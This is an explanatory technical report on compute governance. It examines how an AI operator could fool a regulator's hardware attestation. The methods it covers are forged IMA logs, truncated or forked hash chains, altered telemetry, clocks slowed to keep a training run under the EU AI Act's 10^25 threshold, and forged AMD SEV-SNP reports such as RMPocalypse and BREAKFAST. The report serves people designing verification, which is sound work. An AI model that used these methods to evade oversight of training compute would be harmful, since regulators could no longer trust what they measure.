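The IMA log is better evidence that unapproved software did not run than that approved software did. *Attestation Security*, in the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, explains that an attacker can add fake entries to the log that nobody can distinguish from real ones, because the TPM accepts measurements from any program. Adding entries doesn't help an intruder who needs to remove an incriminating one, but it might let an operator log a required monitoring program without running it.

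IMA also adds few new entries once it has measured most of the files on a machine. Its log can show that a server loaded a training program, but it does not reliably show how often or for how long the program ran.

All of this depends on a trustworthy kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for measuring software at run time on ARM processors, reviews several extensions of IMA and finds that they all inherit the kernel's weaknesses. The verifier relies on the boot log for evidence about the kernel, so an operator who can forge the boot measurements can also forge everything IMA reports.

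Even with an honest kernel, continuous checking produces both false alarms and missed attacks. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime and IMA. Unexpected operating-system updates made legitimate machines fail attestation, and the researchers also found five ways for an attacker to evade detection. Policies that update themselves reduced these problems.

### The gap between check and use

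A measurement describes a file at the moment the kernel hashed it, and the file may have changed by the time a program uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

IMA's designers anticipated this. The *Measurement Bypass-Protection* section of the 2004 IMA paper describes how the kernel watched for attempts to write to a measured file that a program still had open. Rather than block the write, the kernel extended the PCR with a random number and then deleted the number, so the log could not match the PCR again until the machine restarted. Current IMA marks such conflicts with a special log entry and lets the verifier decide whether to trust what follows. The older design used a mismatch to warn of a possible bypass, but Garrett's machine shows why a verifier can't assume that every mismatch is such a warning.

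Programs can also change in memory after the kernel has loaded them. In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this with a small login program. After the machine had measured and loaded the program, they used their control of the kernel to change one instruction in its password check. The program then accepted any wrong password, but the PCRs still matched the original. After they reversed the change, later measurements found nothing unusual. They proposed having the processor's memory hardware alert the TPM whenever measured memory changes, and they built a prototype in a hypervisor.

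The storage device can create the same gap from outside the kernel. Bohling, Müller and colleagues (2020) built an emulated disk that returns one version of the data on the first read and another on later reads. IMA measures the first version, and a program may then receive the second. This matters for compute governance because the operator supplies the disks.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) studies the gap between one attestation and the next. In its example, an electricity sensor reports false readings all month and restores its approved software just before the monthly check. Checking at random times doesn't help, because the malware can erase itself when it detects a request.

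They define security as a game. The verifier chooses a time t0, and the attacker controls all the device's software from then on. At a later time t1, the verifier sends a challenge. The attacker wins if the device passes the check even though its program memory differed from the expected contents at some time between t0 and t1. A scheme is secure if no feasible attacker wins with more than negligible probability.

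Frequent checks could meet this standard only at great cost. Suppose that malware needs a million processor cycles to install itself, do its work and disappear. The device must then start a new check after less than a million cycles of useful work. On the small devices in the study, one check of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles, so the share of time left for useful work is less than

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) = 21.7%

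The device would spend nearly 80% of its time checking itself, and faster malware would make this worse.

Their remedy, called RATA, adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory. Whenever one occurs, the circuit stores the time in a field that software can read but not change, and the attestation report includes this field. The verifier checks that the memory is correct and that the last change came before t0. Malware can't avoid detection by erasing itself, because erasure is also a write. A second version works without a clock. After a change, the circuit stores the verifier's next challenge, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) notes that RATA also makes most checks faster, because the device usually needs to process only the small time field instead of all of its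 memory.

RATA has a formally verified implementation, but it is designed for devices much simpler than an AI server. These devices have a few kilobytes of memory and cannot run code from the part that holds data. RATA ignores changes to data, and the researchers assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. On a server, programs and data share a large memory that changes constantly, so the time of the last change would mean little unless the hardware could distinguish changes to code from changes to data.

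Work on larger systems has mostly tried to protect the software that does the measuring. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) puts the measuring code and its records in a protected region that an application can't alter, even if the application turns hostile after loading. A hostile application is a weaker adversary than an operator who controls the kernel. Many practical tools don't check memory at run time. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a tool for catching cheats in computer games and acknowledges that neither this tool nor Keylime inspects memory while programs run.

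In a MITRE draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) call current cloud attestation "overwhelmingly static". They propose that software inside a TEE or next to it regularly check the platform, the software image and the running system. There would still be intervals between checks. The draft's companion threat model, MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), excludes physical attacks on the assumption that the cloud provider will prevent them. In compute governance, the provider may be the party the regulator is checking.

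### Altering, truncating, forking and omitting records

The extend rule can protect any log, including a record of training jobs. Take five entries, e1 to e5, and a fixed starting value h0. The host links them in a hash chain:

h1 = H(h0 || e1)

h2 = H(h1 || e2)

h3 = H(h2 || e3)

h4 = H(h3 || e4)

h5 = H(h4 || e5)

Suppose the host hides the last two jobs by deleting e4 and e5 and presenting the first three entries with h3 as the latest hash. The verifier recomputes h1, h2 and h3, and all three match. The shortened chain is valid because it is identical to the log after the third job.

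The verifier can detect this truncation only if it has evidence from outside the log that the chain went further. If the host has already sent it h5, the hash computed from the three entries won't match. If the verifier has received only h4, it can tell that e4 is missing but has no evidence that e5 existed. If the last hash it received was h3, it cannot detect the truncation.

A hash chain alone can't reveal every alteration to the log. If the host changes only e2, the old h2 no longer matches. But the calculation involves no secret, so the host can recompute every hash from h2 onwards and present a consistent chain. To detect this, the verifier again needs a copy of h5 that the host can't change.

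A host can also fork the log by showing one regulator e4 and e5 after e3, and showing another regulator two different entries. Both chains verify, even if each regulator holds the latest hash of its own version. The regulators can discover the fork only by comparing hashes or by using a common witness that accepts a single successor to h3.

None of these checks can detect an omitted record. If the host runs a sixth job without logging it, the log still looks complete, h5 is still its correct hash, and neither the chain nor any copy of h5 contains a trace of that job.

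### What counters and outside witnesses add

A PCR partly protects against omissions because it holds the latest hash where the host can't simply overwrite it. A verifier can detect a truncated IMA log by checking it against a current quote. But the PCR resets at every restart, and a training run may span many restarts, so the verifier also needs a way to tell whether the host has left out a whole session between restarts.

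A monotonic counter, a hardware counter that software can increase but never decrease, can help detect missing entries. Many TPMs provide one. If the host must increase the counter for each entry, a signed reading of 5 with a three-entry log shows that two entries are missing. The reading does not reveal what they contained, so the host could replace them with two invented entries. To prevent this, the hardware must sign the counter value together with the latest hash each time the host adds an entry. Even then, the host can run a job without writing an entry or increasing the counter.

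MITRE combines signed sequence numbers with regular messages called heartbeats. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the verifier stops trusting the machine. According to the threat model, cryptography can't force a compromised reporter to send bad news. Heartbeats make total silence suspicious, but a reporter can send every message on time and still leave out events.

An outside witness stores hashes or reports beyond the host's reach. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a way to store Keylime's attestation policies, and the records linking each signing key to its TPM, in Rekor, a tamper-resistant public ledger. If an attacker compromises the server that registers these keys, the ledger helps investigators work out which attestation records depended on that server, but recording a false registration does not make it true. A host that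 deposits a hash once a day can still rewrite everything since the last deposit.

### Training telemetry

AI data centres already keep detailed records of their work that a regulator might hope to use, but most of these records come from software that the operator controls.

| Record | Where it comes from | How an operator could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | Job-scheduling software on the operator's servers | Edit the records, or start a job without using the scheduler |
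| Chip activity, memory use and energy | Counters in the chip, which the host's driver normally reads and passes on | Alter the driver or the software that collects its readings |
| Power drawn by a server | Usually a management controller on the motherboard, separate from the main processor | Alter the controller's firmware or the database that stores its readings |
| Power drawn by a rack | A separate meter, usually the operator's own | Alter the meter, its wiring or the stored readings |
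| Electricity supplied to the site | The electricity company's meter | Bypass the meter or use another source of power |

Hash-chaining the scheduler's records would make them harder to edit later if the operator regularly lodged the latest hash with someone else. It would not reveal a job that never went through the scheduler. A driver counter may start from a correct count in hardware, but unless the chip signs that count, the verifier receives only what the host passes on. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a similar weakness in monitoring programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel checks these programs when it loads them, but an attacker may alter them afterwards, and they can then give false data to the tools that depend on them.

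Separate equipment such as a power meter makes its own record whether or not the host reports a job, while counters and witnesses protect a record that somebody has already made. Suppose that a data centre's scheduler accounts for 6 gigawatt-hours of computing in a month, but the electricity company's meter shows 10 after an allowance for cooling. The regulator then has reason to ask about the other 4, even if the scheduler's log is an intact hash chain. The meter can't show whether that energy went to training or to answering customers' questions, and a small hidden job could fit within the error in the cooling allowance. Resolving the difference would require an account of what every chip was doing during the month.

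## How the host can falsify clocks and timestamps

An account of what every chip did in a month must state when each job ran and for how long. The hardware can sign these times, but the host can often change the clock they come from. An understated duration is a particular problem because it makes a training run look smaller than it was.

### What a slow clock does to a training estimate

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then test for those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Act's revision in July 2026 left the threshold unchanged, although CCIA, a technology industry group, had called it outdated and wanted the revision to raise it (Euronews, 2025). Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*,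 which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July, still gives 10^25, and none of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* affects it. The European Commission can amend the figure separately as technology advances.

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating training compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. These are realistic values: a study published by the EU's Joint Research Centre puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 and typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so

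C = 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

Now suppose that L comes from a clock running 10% slow. It records 27 days, or 2,332,800 seconds, and the estimate becomes

C = 10,000 × 2,332,800 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 0.93 × 10^25

The run now appears to be below the threshold, although every other figure in the calculation is true. A clock running 3.6% slow would have been enough to make it appear so.

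An error this small would be hard to notice. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. It also lets developers estimate compute without a clock, by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and by 6. But in the Joint Research Centre study, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a regulator who saw a 10% gap between them would have no reason to suspect the clock.

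A slow clock distorts the estimate only under some ways of measuring utilisation. If the operator divides the operations performed by the number possible in time L, a slow clock raises utilisation by the same factor that it shortens L, so the two errors cancel. But if the operator reports utilisation as a share of time, such as the fraction of the run when the chips were busy, the clock shortens the busy time and the total time equally. The share stays the same while L is too short, so C comes out too low.

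A signed count of operations from inside the chip would not have this error, because the regulator would no longer need L.

### Where a protected program gets the time

Much of the research on how a program inside a TEE can tell the time is about Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a single program. The isolated part is called an enclave.

The operating system is the simplest source of time, but a modified kernel can return any value. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that enclaves on the first SGX processors needed the host's help even to read the processor's own counter.

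The time-stamp counter goes up at a fixed rate on recent Intel processors, so a program can calculate elapsed time by dividing the increase by the rate. Newer SGX processors let an enclave read the counter directly, and the host can't change it while the enclave is running. But the operating system decides when to interrupt the enclave, and privileged software can write a new value to the counter during the interruption.

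On a machine with a hypervisor, a virtual machine may not see the true counter. The hypervisor can set a multiplier and an offset, and the processor applies them to every reading:

guest's reading = true counter × multiplier + offset

Hypervisors have a legitimate use for these settings when they move a running virtual machine to another server, where the counter will have a different value and may run at a different speed. Without an adjustment, the virtual machine's clock would jump or change pace. But the same settings let a dishonest host choose how fast time passes for the guest. With a multiplier of 0.9, the guest's clock advances 27 days in 30. The host can also set the guest's clock back by lowering the offset, for example to hide a long pause. A verifier can't treat the use of these settings as evidence of tampering, because honest cloud providers need them too.

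A TPM also contains a clock, and a design called T3E uses it to give enclaves the time. The host can't forge the TPM's signed readings, but it can delay them. Each reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so the enclave has to use it more than once. T3E limits the number of uses and, when they run out, stops the program until the next reading arrives. A host that delays readings therefore also slows the program, which its users may notice. Bettinger and colleagues object that the right limit depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. They also point out that the TPM's owner can set its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. In compute governance the owner is the operator, and a clock running 32.5% slow would reduce the estimate in the example to 0.70 × 10^25.

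The last common source is a time server on the network. The program notes the time on its own clock when it sends a request (T1) and when it receives the reply (T4). The server reports when it received the request (T2) and when it replied (T3). The program then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. If the host delays the reply by d, T4 rises by d and the offset falls by d/2, so the program sets its clock back by d/2. If the host delays the request instead, the program moves its clock forward by d/2. Encryption doesn't help, because the host delays the messages without changing them. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) acknowledges that secure versions of the network time protocol do not defend against such delays.

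To make a month look three days shorter in this way, the host would have to delay a reply by six days. A program could reject such a late reply, unless the host had also slowed the counter the program uses to time its wait.

### Clocks kept by a group of enclaves

Triad tries to solve this by having three enclaves on different servers help one another keep time:

1. Each enclave calibrates its counter against an outside time server.
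2. While it runs without interruption, it keeps updating a stored time from the counter.
3. After an interruption, it stops trusting the stored time and asks another enclave. If the answer is later than its own stored time, it adopts the answer. Otherwise it moves its own time forward by the smallest possible step, so that its clock never goes backwards.
4. If an interruption has affected all three at once, it asks the outside server.

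Each enclave also checks the counter's speed by counting how many simple instructions the processor executes in two milliseconds. If the count differs from the calibration by more than 5%, the enclave shuts down.

Fernandez and colleagues claim that Triad gives trustworthy timestamps that always increase and have a bounded error, even when an adversary controls the operating systems. In their tests, each clock's average error was below a millisecond and the largest single error was about 28 milliseconds. But the bound is the length of the interruption plus the network delay, and the host controls both. The bound stays small only because they assume the adversary is reluctant to make the service unavailable for long.

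Triad's designers did not test the protocol against an attacker, and their code was not public. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) rebuilt it from the published description and attacked it in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. They note that Intel deprecated SGX's own trusted time function in 2020, which leaves enclaves dependent on designs like Triad.

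The weakness was in the calibration. An enclave asks the time server to reply either immediately or after one second, and compares how far the counter advances in each case. On the researchers' machine, the counter advanced by about 2,900 million in a second. If the host delays only the one-second replies, by a tenth of a second, the difference between the two cases grows to 1.1 seconds. The enclave then counts about 3,190 million steps as one second, and in the experiment its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Counting instructions doesn't reveal this, because the counter itself is running normally. Encryption hides which delay the enclave requested, but the host can guess it from how long the reply takes.

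A clock this slow would record about 27.3 days of a 30-day run and lower the example's estimate to 0.94 × 10^25. The attack worked best when the compromised enclave was rarely interrupted, because it then rarely contacted the others. The operating system controls how often the enclave is interrupted.

Delaying the immediate replies instead sped up the compromised clock, which gained 113 milliseconds every second. After an interruption, honest servers adopted any later time they received, so they followed the fastest clock and passed its time on to others. One compromised server could push the honest servers' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. Under-reporting a training run requires a slow clock, but a fast one could make a time-limited permission expire early.

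TriHaRd is the same group's attempt to repair the design. It measures the counter's speed over a long period, about 100 seconds, then corrects the clock only in small steps. Enclaves compare their clocks but never copy a later time. Each enclave must repeat the comparison at least every 1.5 seconds, even if nothing has interrupted it, so the host can no longer isolate it by leaving it undisturbed. An enclave also raises an alarm if the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption.

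Without an attack, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within a millisecond of the reference. Bettinger and colleagues then slowed the clock on one of three servers and moved it forward just before each comparison to hide the error. The false clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the true time, whereas a similar attack on Triad made a clock lose 93 milliseconds every second. The attacked server could supply timestamps only 60% of the time. When they tried a fast clock, the other servers detected it and the compromised server became unavailable. They ran these attacks on a single machine because the rented cloud servers in their other tests lacked a feature that TriHaRd needs to detect interruptions.

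TriHaRd still assumes that most of the servers have honest hosts. It tolerates one dishonest host among three servers, or two among five. That assumption is reasonable when the servers belong to different people, but an AI company runs every server in its own data centre. The regulator could add enough of its own servers to form a majority, but if it is already in regular contact with the operator's machines, it can time them with its own clock instead.

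### Protected counters in confidential virtual machines

TEEs that isolate whole virtual machines have started to remove the hypervisor's control over the counter. Bettinger and colleagues describe how the hardware in Intel's version, TDX, detects an offset that the hypervisor introduces while the virtual machine is paused, and raises an error when the virtual machine resumes. Software inside the virtual machine can't change the counter either.

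AMD's equivalent is Secure TSC, named after the time-stamp counter. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (2023), the hypervisor requests a counter frequency when it creates the virtual machine, but AMD's security processor sets the scale and offset. Dadhania explains in *x86/sev*, a change that added Linux support for the feature, that the hypervisor can't alter these settings after launch. The hypervisor carries the messages between the virtual machine and the security processor, but encryption keeps it from reading or changing them.

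A hypervisor might still intercept the instruction that reads the counter and return a false value. Another Linux change, in Patchew's *x86/sev*, makes the virtual machine shut down if the hypervisor does this. Even without tampering, the frequency that Secure TSC reported was typically about 0.2% off the true average, and Dadhania later submitted a patch to correct it. Over 30 days, that error adds up to 86 minutes, which makes no difference in the example.

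These features defeat the attack with a multiplier of 0.9, which is a large improvement for a cloud customer. They help a regulator less, because the operator may also have written the software inside the virtual machine. That software could read 30 days from an accurate counter and write 27 in its log. The regulator would have to approve the software, then rely on the attestation report to show that the approved version was running with the protected counter switched on. The counter also measures time only within one session, and a long training run may have many sessions.

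### Evidence of time from outside the machine

Regulators have accurate clocks of their own, so they can date some records without trusting any clock on the operator's premises.

The hardware can show that a record was made after time T by including in it a value that nobody could have predicted before T. When a verifier requests a report, the verifier's nonce serves this purpose. At other times, the hardware can use a public value, such as the result of a lottery draw or random numbers that a public body publishes every minute. If the operator supplies yesterday's value instead of today's, the verifier can still correctly conclude that the record was made after yesterday's value appeared, but not that it was made after today's.

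To show that a record existed before time T, the operator can send its hash to an outside party, which signs the hash together with the current time. An internet standard has defined timestamping services of this kind since 2001. The outside party doesn't need to see the record, so training logs can stay confidential. If the host delays the hash, the timestamp will be later than necessary but still correct. This depends on the outside party's honesty, so the operator must use one it doesn't control, or several.

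Proving that a job lasted a certain time is harder. If the first entry in a training log contains a public value from 1 June, and an outside party timestamps the last entry on 1 July, the whole log was written within 30 days. But the training may have begun before the first entry or continued after the last, so the regulator can't conclude that it took at most 30 days.

Regular contact with the regulator exposes a slow clock. If a server sends the regulator its clock reading and the latest hash of its log once a day, a clock running 10% slow will be 2.4 hours behind after the first day and three days behind after a month. Ordinary network delays can't explain such a gap. Bettinger and colleagues need much greater precision because they consider uses such as auctions, where milliseconds can matter. Milliseconds also matter when a verifier tries to infer a chip's location by timing signals,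 but not when it times a month of training. A slow clock is mainly a danger where the regulator accepts durations from the operator's log without checking them against its own clock, or where the operator keeps its servers disconnected from outside networks.

The regulator would still know only how much time had passed, not how much of it the chips had spent training. It could assume they had worked at full speed throughout, which in the example would give 2.59 × 10^25 operations, about two and a half times the true figure. Any job on those 10,000 chips that lasted more than 11.6 days would then count as over the threshold, so honest operators would want a way to prove their chips had been idle or less than fully used.

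Car makers face a smaller version of this problem when they charge drivers for features by usage time. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, point out that a driver who could falsify the timer could under-report usage. In their design, trusted firmware beneath the operating system records how long a protected program has actually run, adding only about 50 lines of code. They assume an adversary who may own the device and control its operating system, much like an operator under a training limit, but who cannot compromise the firmware or the hardware. A similar timer for AI chips would therefore need firmware that the operator could not replace.

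## How a host forges the reports of confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines are meant to take the host out of the trusted computing base, so a regulator could use their reports to check that an operator was running approved software with a protected clock. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four software attacks in which a dishonest host made a genuine AMD processor sign a false report.

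### How SEV-SNP protects and measures a guest

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the cloud companies that use it (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025, *RMPocalypse*). Customers have to trust only the hardware, its microcode, a security processor's firmware, and the software inside their own virtual machine, or guest (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*). AMD explicitly treats the hypervisor and the boot firmware as untrusted. SEV-SNP therefore promises more than measured boot, in which the boot firmware often takes the first measurement.

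The security processor is a small separate core on the same chip as the main cores, and AMD writes and signs its firmware. It starts before the main cores, sets an encryption key for each guest's memory, and signs the attestation reports.

Encryption alone would not protect a guest, because the hypervisor decides where in physical memory each 4-kilobyte page of the guest goes. Under an earlier AMD design, it could swap two encrypted pages without being able to read either. Schlüter and Shinde give the example of a guest that calls a function to check a password. If the hypervisor swaps in a page whose function always returns success, anyone can log in.

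SEV-SNP prevents such swaps with an ownership table, which AMD calls the reverse map table. For every page of physical memory, the table records which guest owns the page and what address that guest uses for it. The main cores check the table before they write to memory, and the hypervisor can change entries only through a few restricted operations.

Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a table of about 16 gigabytes, which is too large to keep on the chip. AMD stores the table in ordinary memory instead, and some of its entries block the hypervisor's access to the pages that hold the table. This protection isn't in place until the table is complete, so another mechanism has to keep the hypervisor out while the security processor fills in the table at start-up.

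Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, describe how attestation works once the table is in place:

1. When the hypervisor launches a guest, the security processor computes the launch measurement from the guest's initial memory.
2. The security processor stores the measurement in a guest record, along with the guest's policy. The policy includes whether the hypervisor may use debugging functions on the guest.
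3. The guest requests a report and supplies the verifier's nonce. The hypervisor passes on the request, which is encrypted.
4. The security processor puts the measurement, policy and nonce in a report and signs it with a key unique to the chip. AMD vouches for this key.

The guest record is also in ordinary memory. The security processor encrypts it with a key that changes every time the server starts, so the host can't read it. But the security processor doesn't check whether anyone has altered the ciphertext. Only the ownership table stops the host from overwriting the record.

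### What a host gains by changing the guest record

All four attacks get around the ownership table and then change a guest record. Suppose approved software has the launch measurement m and an altered version has m\*. The host launches the approved software and saves a copy of the encrypted m. It then launches the altered software and replaces the encrypted m\* with the saved copy. The security processor decrypts the record, obtains m and signs it.

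All the verifier's checks pass. The signature is genuine, m matches the reference value, and the nonce is correct because the altered guest requested the report and supplied the nonce itself. The hardware measured the software correctly and the host replaced the result afterwards, whereas on the Dell laptop with the altered BIOS, the measurement was false from the beginning. Encryption was the wrong protection because the measurement is not secret. The record needed an integrity check that would detect when the host replaced the current value with an old one.

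The host can also leave the measurement alone and switch on debugging, which lets the hypervisor read and write the guest's memory. A verifier would reject a guest launched with debugging allowed, because the report includes the policy. But the host can wait until the report has passed before it changes the policy in the guest record. It can't choose what the altered ciphertext will decrypt to, but the result is effectively random, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. The chance of success within n attempts is

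1 − (1/2)^n

which is 99.9% for 10 attempts. On average, the host needs two. In 1,006 runs of their attack, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.6 milliseconds.

Here the report was true when the security processor signed it, so this is another gap between check and use. Requesting more reports would not help, because the host can restore the original record before each one.

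An operator subject to a training limit could use the forged measurement to run unapproved training code with the hash of approved code in the attestation report. With debug access, the operator could also rewrite an approved monitoring program in memory after it passed attestation.

### Four ways around the ownership table

The first attack, RMPocalypse, needs only control of the hypervisor. AMD's source code describes two barriers that should keep the main cores from writing to the unfinished table. One is at the cores, and the other is at the memory controller, the circuit through which writes reach memory. Schlüter and Shinde's experiments indicated that the barrier at the cores was missing. The hypervisor could therefore leave a write waiting in a cache, a small store of recently used data, until the security processor finished the table and removed the barrier at the memory controller.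 The write then reached memory unchecked, because the table's own checks apply only before data enters the cache.

A single 8-byte write is enough for the hypervisor to take over the whole table, according to the attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025). The write changes an entry that protects the part of the table it sits in. The hypervisor can then rewrite the neighbouring entries and work outwards until it controls the rest. Schlüter and Shinde proposed putting the start-up barrier at the cores, or emptying the caches before the security processor removes the barrier at the memory controller.

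Fabricked exploits the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. This network sends each request to memory or to a device, such as a network card, according to routing rules. The boot firmware sets the rules for devices because the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. The firmware should then ask the security processor to lock the rules. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde changed the firmware to skip this step, and the security processor set up SEV-SNP without checking that the rules were locked. The hypervisor could then divert the security processor's writes to an address where no device existed. The security processor reported success, but the table still had the contents the hypervisor had chosen.

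Another cause, besides the missing lock, was the order in which the network applied its routing rules. It applied the rules for devices before the rules for memory when a request came from the security processor, but not when it came from the main cores. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a hardware bug or intentional. They recommend that the security processor check or set the lock and then rebuild its own map of memory. Correcting the routing itself might require a new generation of processors.

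BREAKFAST requires no change to the boot firmware. Giersfeld and colleagues describe it as a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged component to act on their behalf. The hypervisor can choose the addresses at which some of the chip's internal devices respond. The researchers mapped one of these devices to addresses that the security processor treated as memory, then requested a routine operation on those addresses. The security processor's memory checks passed, but it wrote to the device instead, using the highest of the chip's eight privilege levels.

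This gave the team control of the network that configures the whole chip. They switched off the check that keeps attached devices out of guests' memory, which let a graphics card alter guest records. Switching off the check took about 133 milliseconds, once each time the server started. After that, turning on debugging took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded in all 100,000 trials.

Mior is the most recent of the four. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the ETH Zurich team again diverted the security processor's writes, this time to the memory of a graphics card. The team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them. Because the card could return the correct values, start-up finished without an error even though part of the real table was never filled in. In a second test, the researchers gave a malicious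 guest the measurement of a harmless one. They had modified the boot firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked.

Zen 3, 4 and 5 in the table below are generations of AMD processors, the oldest of which reached servers in 2021.

| Attack | What the host controlled | Processors tested | Success in tests | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | 100% | CVE-2025-0033; fixes released in October 2025 |
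| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 | Forgery worked every time | CVE-2025-54510; fixed |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor and an attached device | Zen 4 and 5 | Debugging switched on in 100,000 of 100,000 trials | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972; security advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | Zen 5 | Debugging switched on in 1,000 of 1,000 trials | Security processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

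Fabricked and Mior each tested a single processor model. Older generations may be vulnerable too, but neither paper tested them, for lack of suitable equipment. The need for an attached device would not hinder an AI company, whose servers are full of graphics cards or similar chips. The number of servers would not hinder it either, because an operator could install a modified hypervisor on a thousand machines in much the same way as any other update, whereas a hardware attack would require somebody to work on each machine.

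### Untrusted software sets up the machine

AMD excludes the hypervisor and boot firmware from the trusted computing base, but both help configure the chip. The security processor relies on that configuration whenever it writes to memory. If its writes go to the wrong place, the processor's firmware can produce a false report even when it is genuine and unmodified. The trusted computing base therefore includes every setting that affects where those writes go, whether or not AMD lists it.

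The security processor checks much of this configuration. It refuses to start SEV-SNP if certain settings are unlocked or differ between cores, and it checks that the ownership table lies in real memory. But the checks must cover every setting that matters, because an attacker needs only one that they miss. Giersfeld and colleagues warn that even the public lists of the chip's internal devices may be incomplete.

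A fifth attack supports this diagnosis. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a setting that determines whether the security processor's memory requests take account of newer data in the main cores' caches. The hypervisor could change this setting on both Zen 4 and Zen 5, which made the security processor work from out-of-date memory. Later writes from the caches could also replace what the security processor had written. The host could again forge a guest record, even though every request went to the right place.

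A regulator could remove some of these options by requiring motherboards that run only firmware signed by their maker. This would block the preparation for Fabricked and Mior, as long as the maker didn't sign a vulnerable version for the operator. It would not block RMPocalypse, BREAKFAST or Staleus, which work without changing the boot firmware. According to Schlüter and colleagues, SEV-SNP doesn't take such protection into account, so the regulator would need other evidence that a server had it.

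### What Intel does differently

Intel's equivalent, TDX, does not depend on a separate security processor. Schlüter and colleagues explain that signed modules and microcode-like code on the main cores check how the boot firmware has configured the machine. Intel also supplies signed software for particular motherboards, whereas AMD lets the board's maker set much of the routing and then checks the result. Staleus works by giving a security processor and the main cores different views of memory, so it does not apply to TDX.

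An earlier Google review considered the threat of malicious boot firmware to TDX and found no weaknesses, though it criticised the lack of specifications and source code. This is some evidence in Intel's favour. The small number of published attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Fabricked team also wanted to study Intel's checks but gave up because they were proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published the source code of some of its firmware, which helped the team find the flaws, so a regulator that only counted published attacks would penalise AMD for its openness.

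Intel's TDX has also had serious flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, with some fixes still pending. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, also forged TDX reports, but they needed an interposer on the server's memory.

### When the report is true but the guest is not safe

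A host may not need to forge a report if it can attack the guest after a true one is issued. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues interfered with the part of an AMD processor that tracks a program's stack, the memory where the program stores its place and its temporary data. By altering the guest's stack pointer, a host can extract secrets and gain higher privileges inside the guest. This breaches the guest's integrity, because the approved software no longer behaves as written.

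Skyfall breaches secrecy by letting privileged software read sensitive data left behind in an AMD processor's cache, according to the website *SKYFALL*. The Hacker News reports that the researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, read part of a guest's saved state after making the guest fail to start. They recovered a disk-encryption key from a test guest, which they had modified to pause while the key was accessible. They say a real attacker could instead run the guest step by step until the key appeared.

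Loss of secrecy mainly harms cloud customers, since an operator under a training limit already knows what it is training. But a regulator may rely on a secret inside the guest. For example, approved monitoring software might create a signing key, include the public half in its attestation report and sign the training log with the secret half. An operator who stole the secret half could sign a false log outside the guest, and the log would pass every check.

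### Whether patches answer the problem

AMD could reply, with some justification, that these are bugs and that it has been fixing them. Each attack had specific causes, and Giersfeld and colleagues say that removing any one of BREAKFAST's three causes would have prevented it. Nothing in the four papers suggests that a processor can't measure software reliably. A customer who installs the fixes and rejects older firmware is protected against the attacks AMD has fixed.

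The history is less reassuring about unpublished flaws. Mior and Fabricked both divert the same processor's writes, yet Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the fix for Fabricked. BREAKFAST calls the weaknesses in AMD's internal network systemic and distinguishes stop-gap fixes from deeper changes, some of which may need new hardware. Its proposed fixes are untested because only AMD can change the parts concerned.

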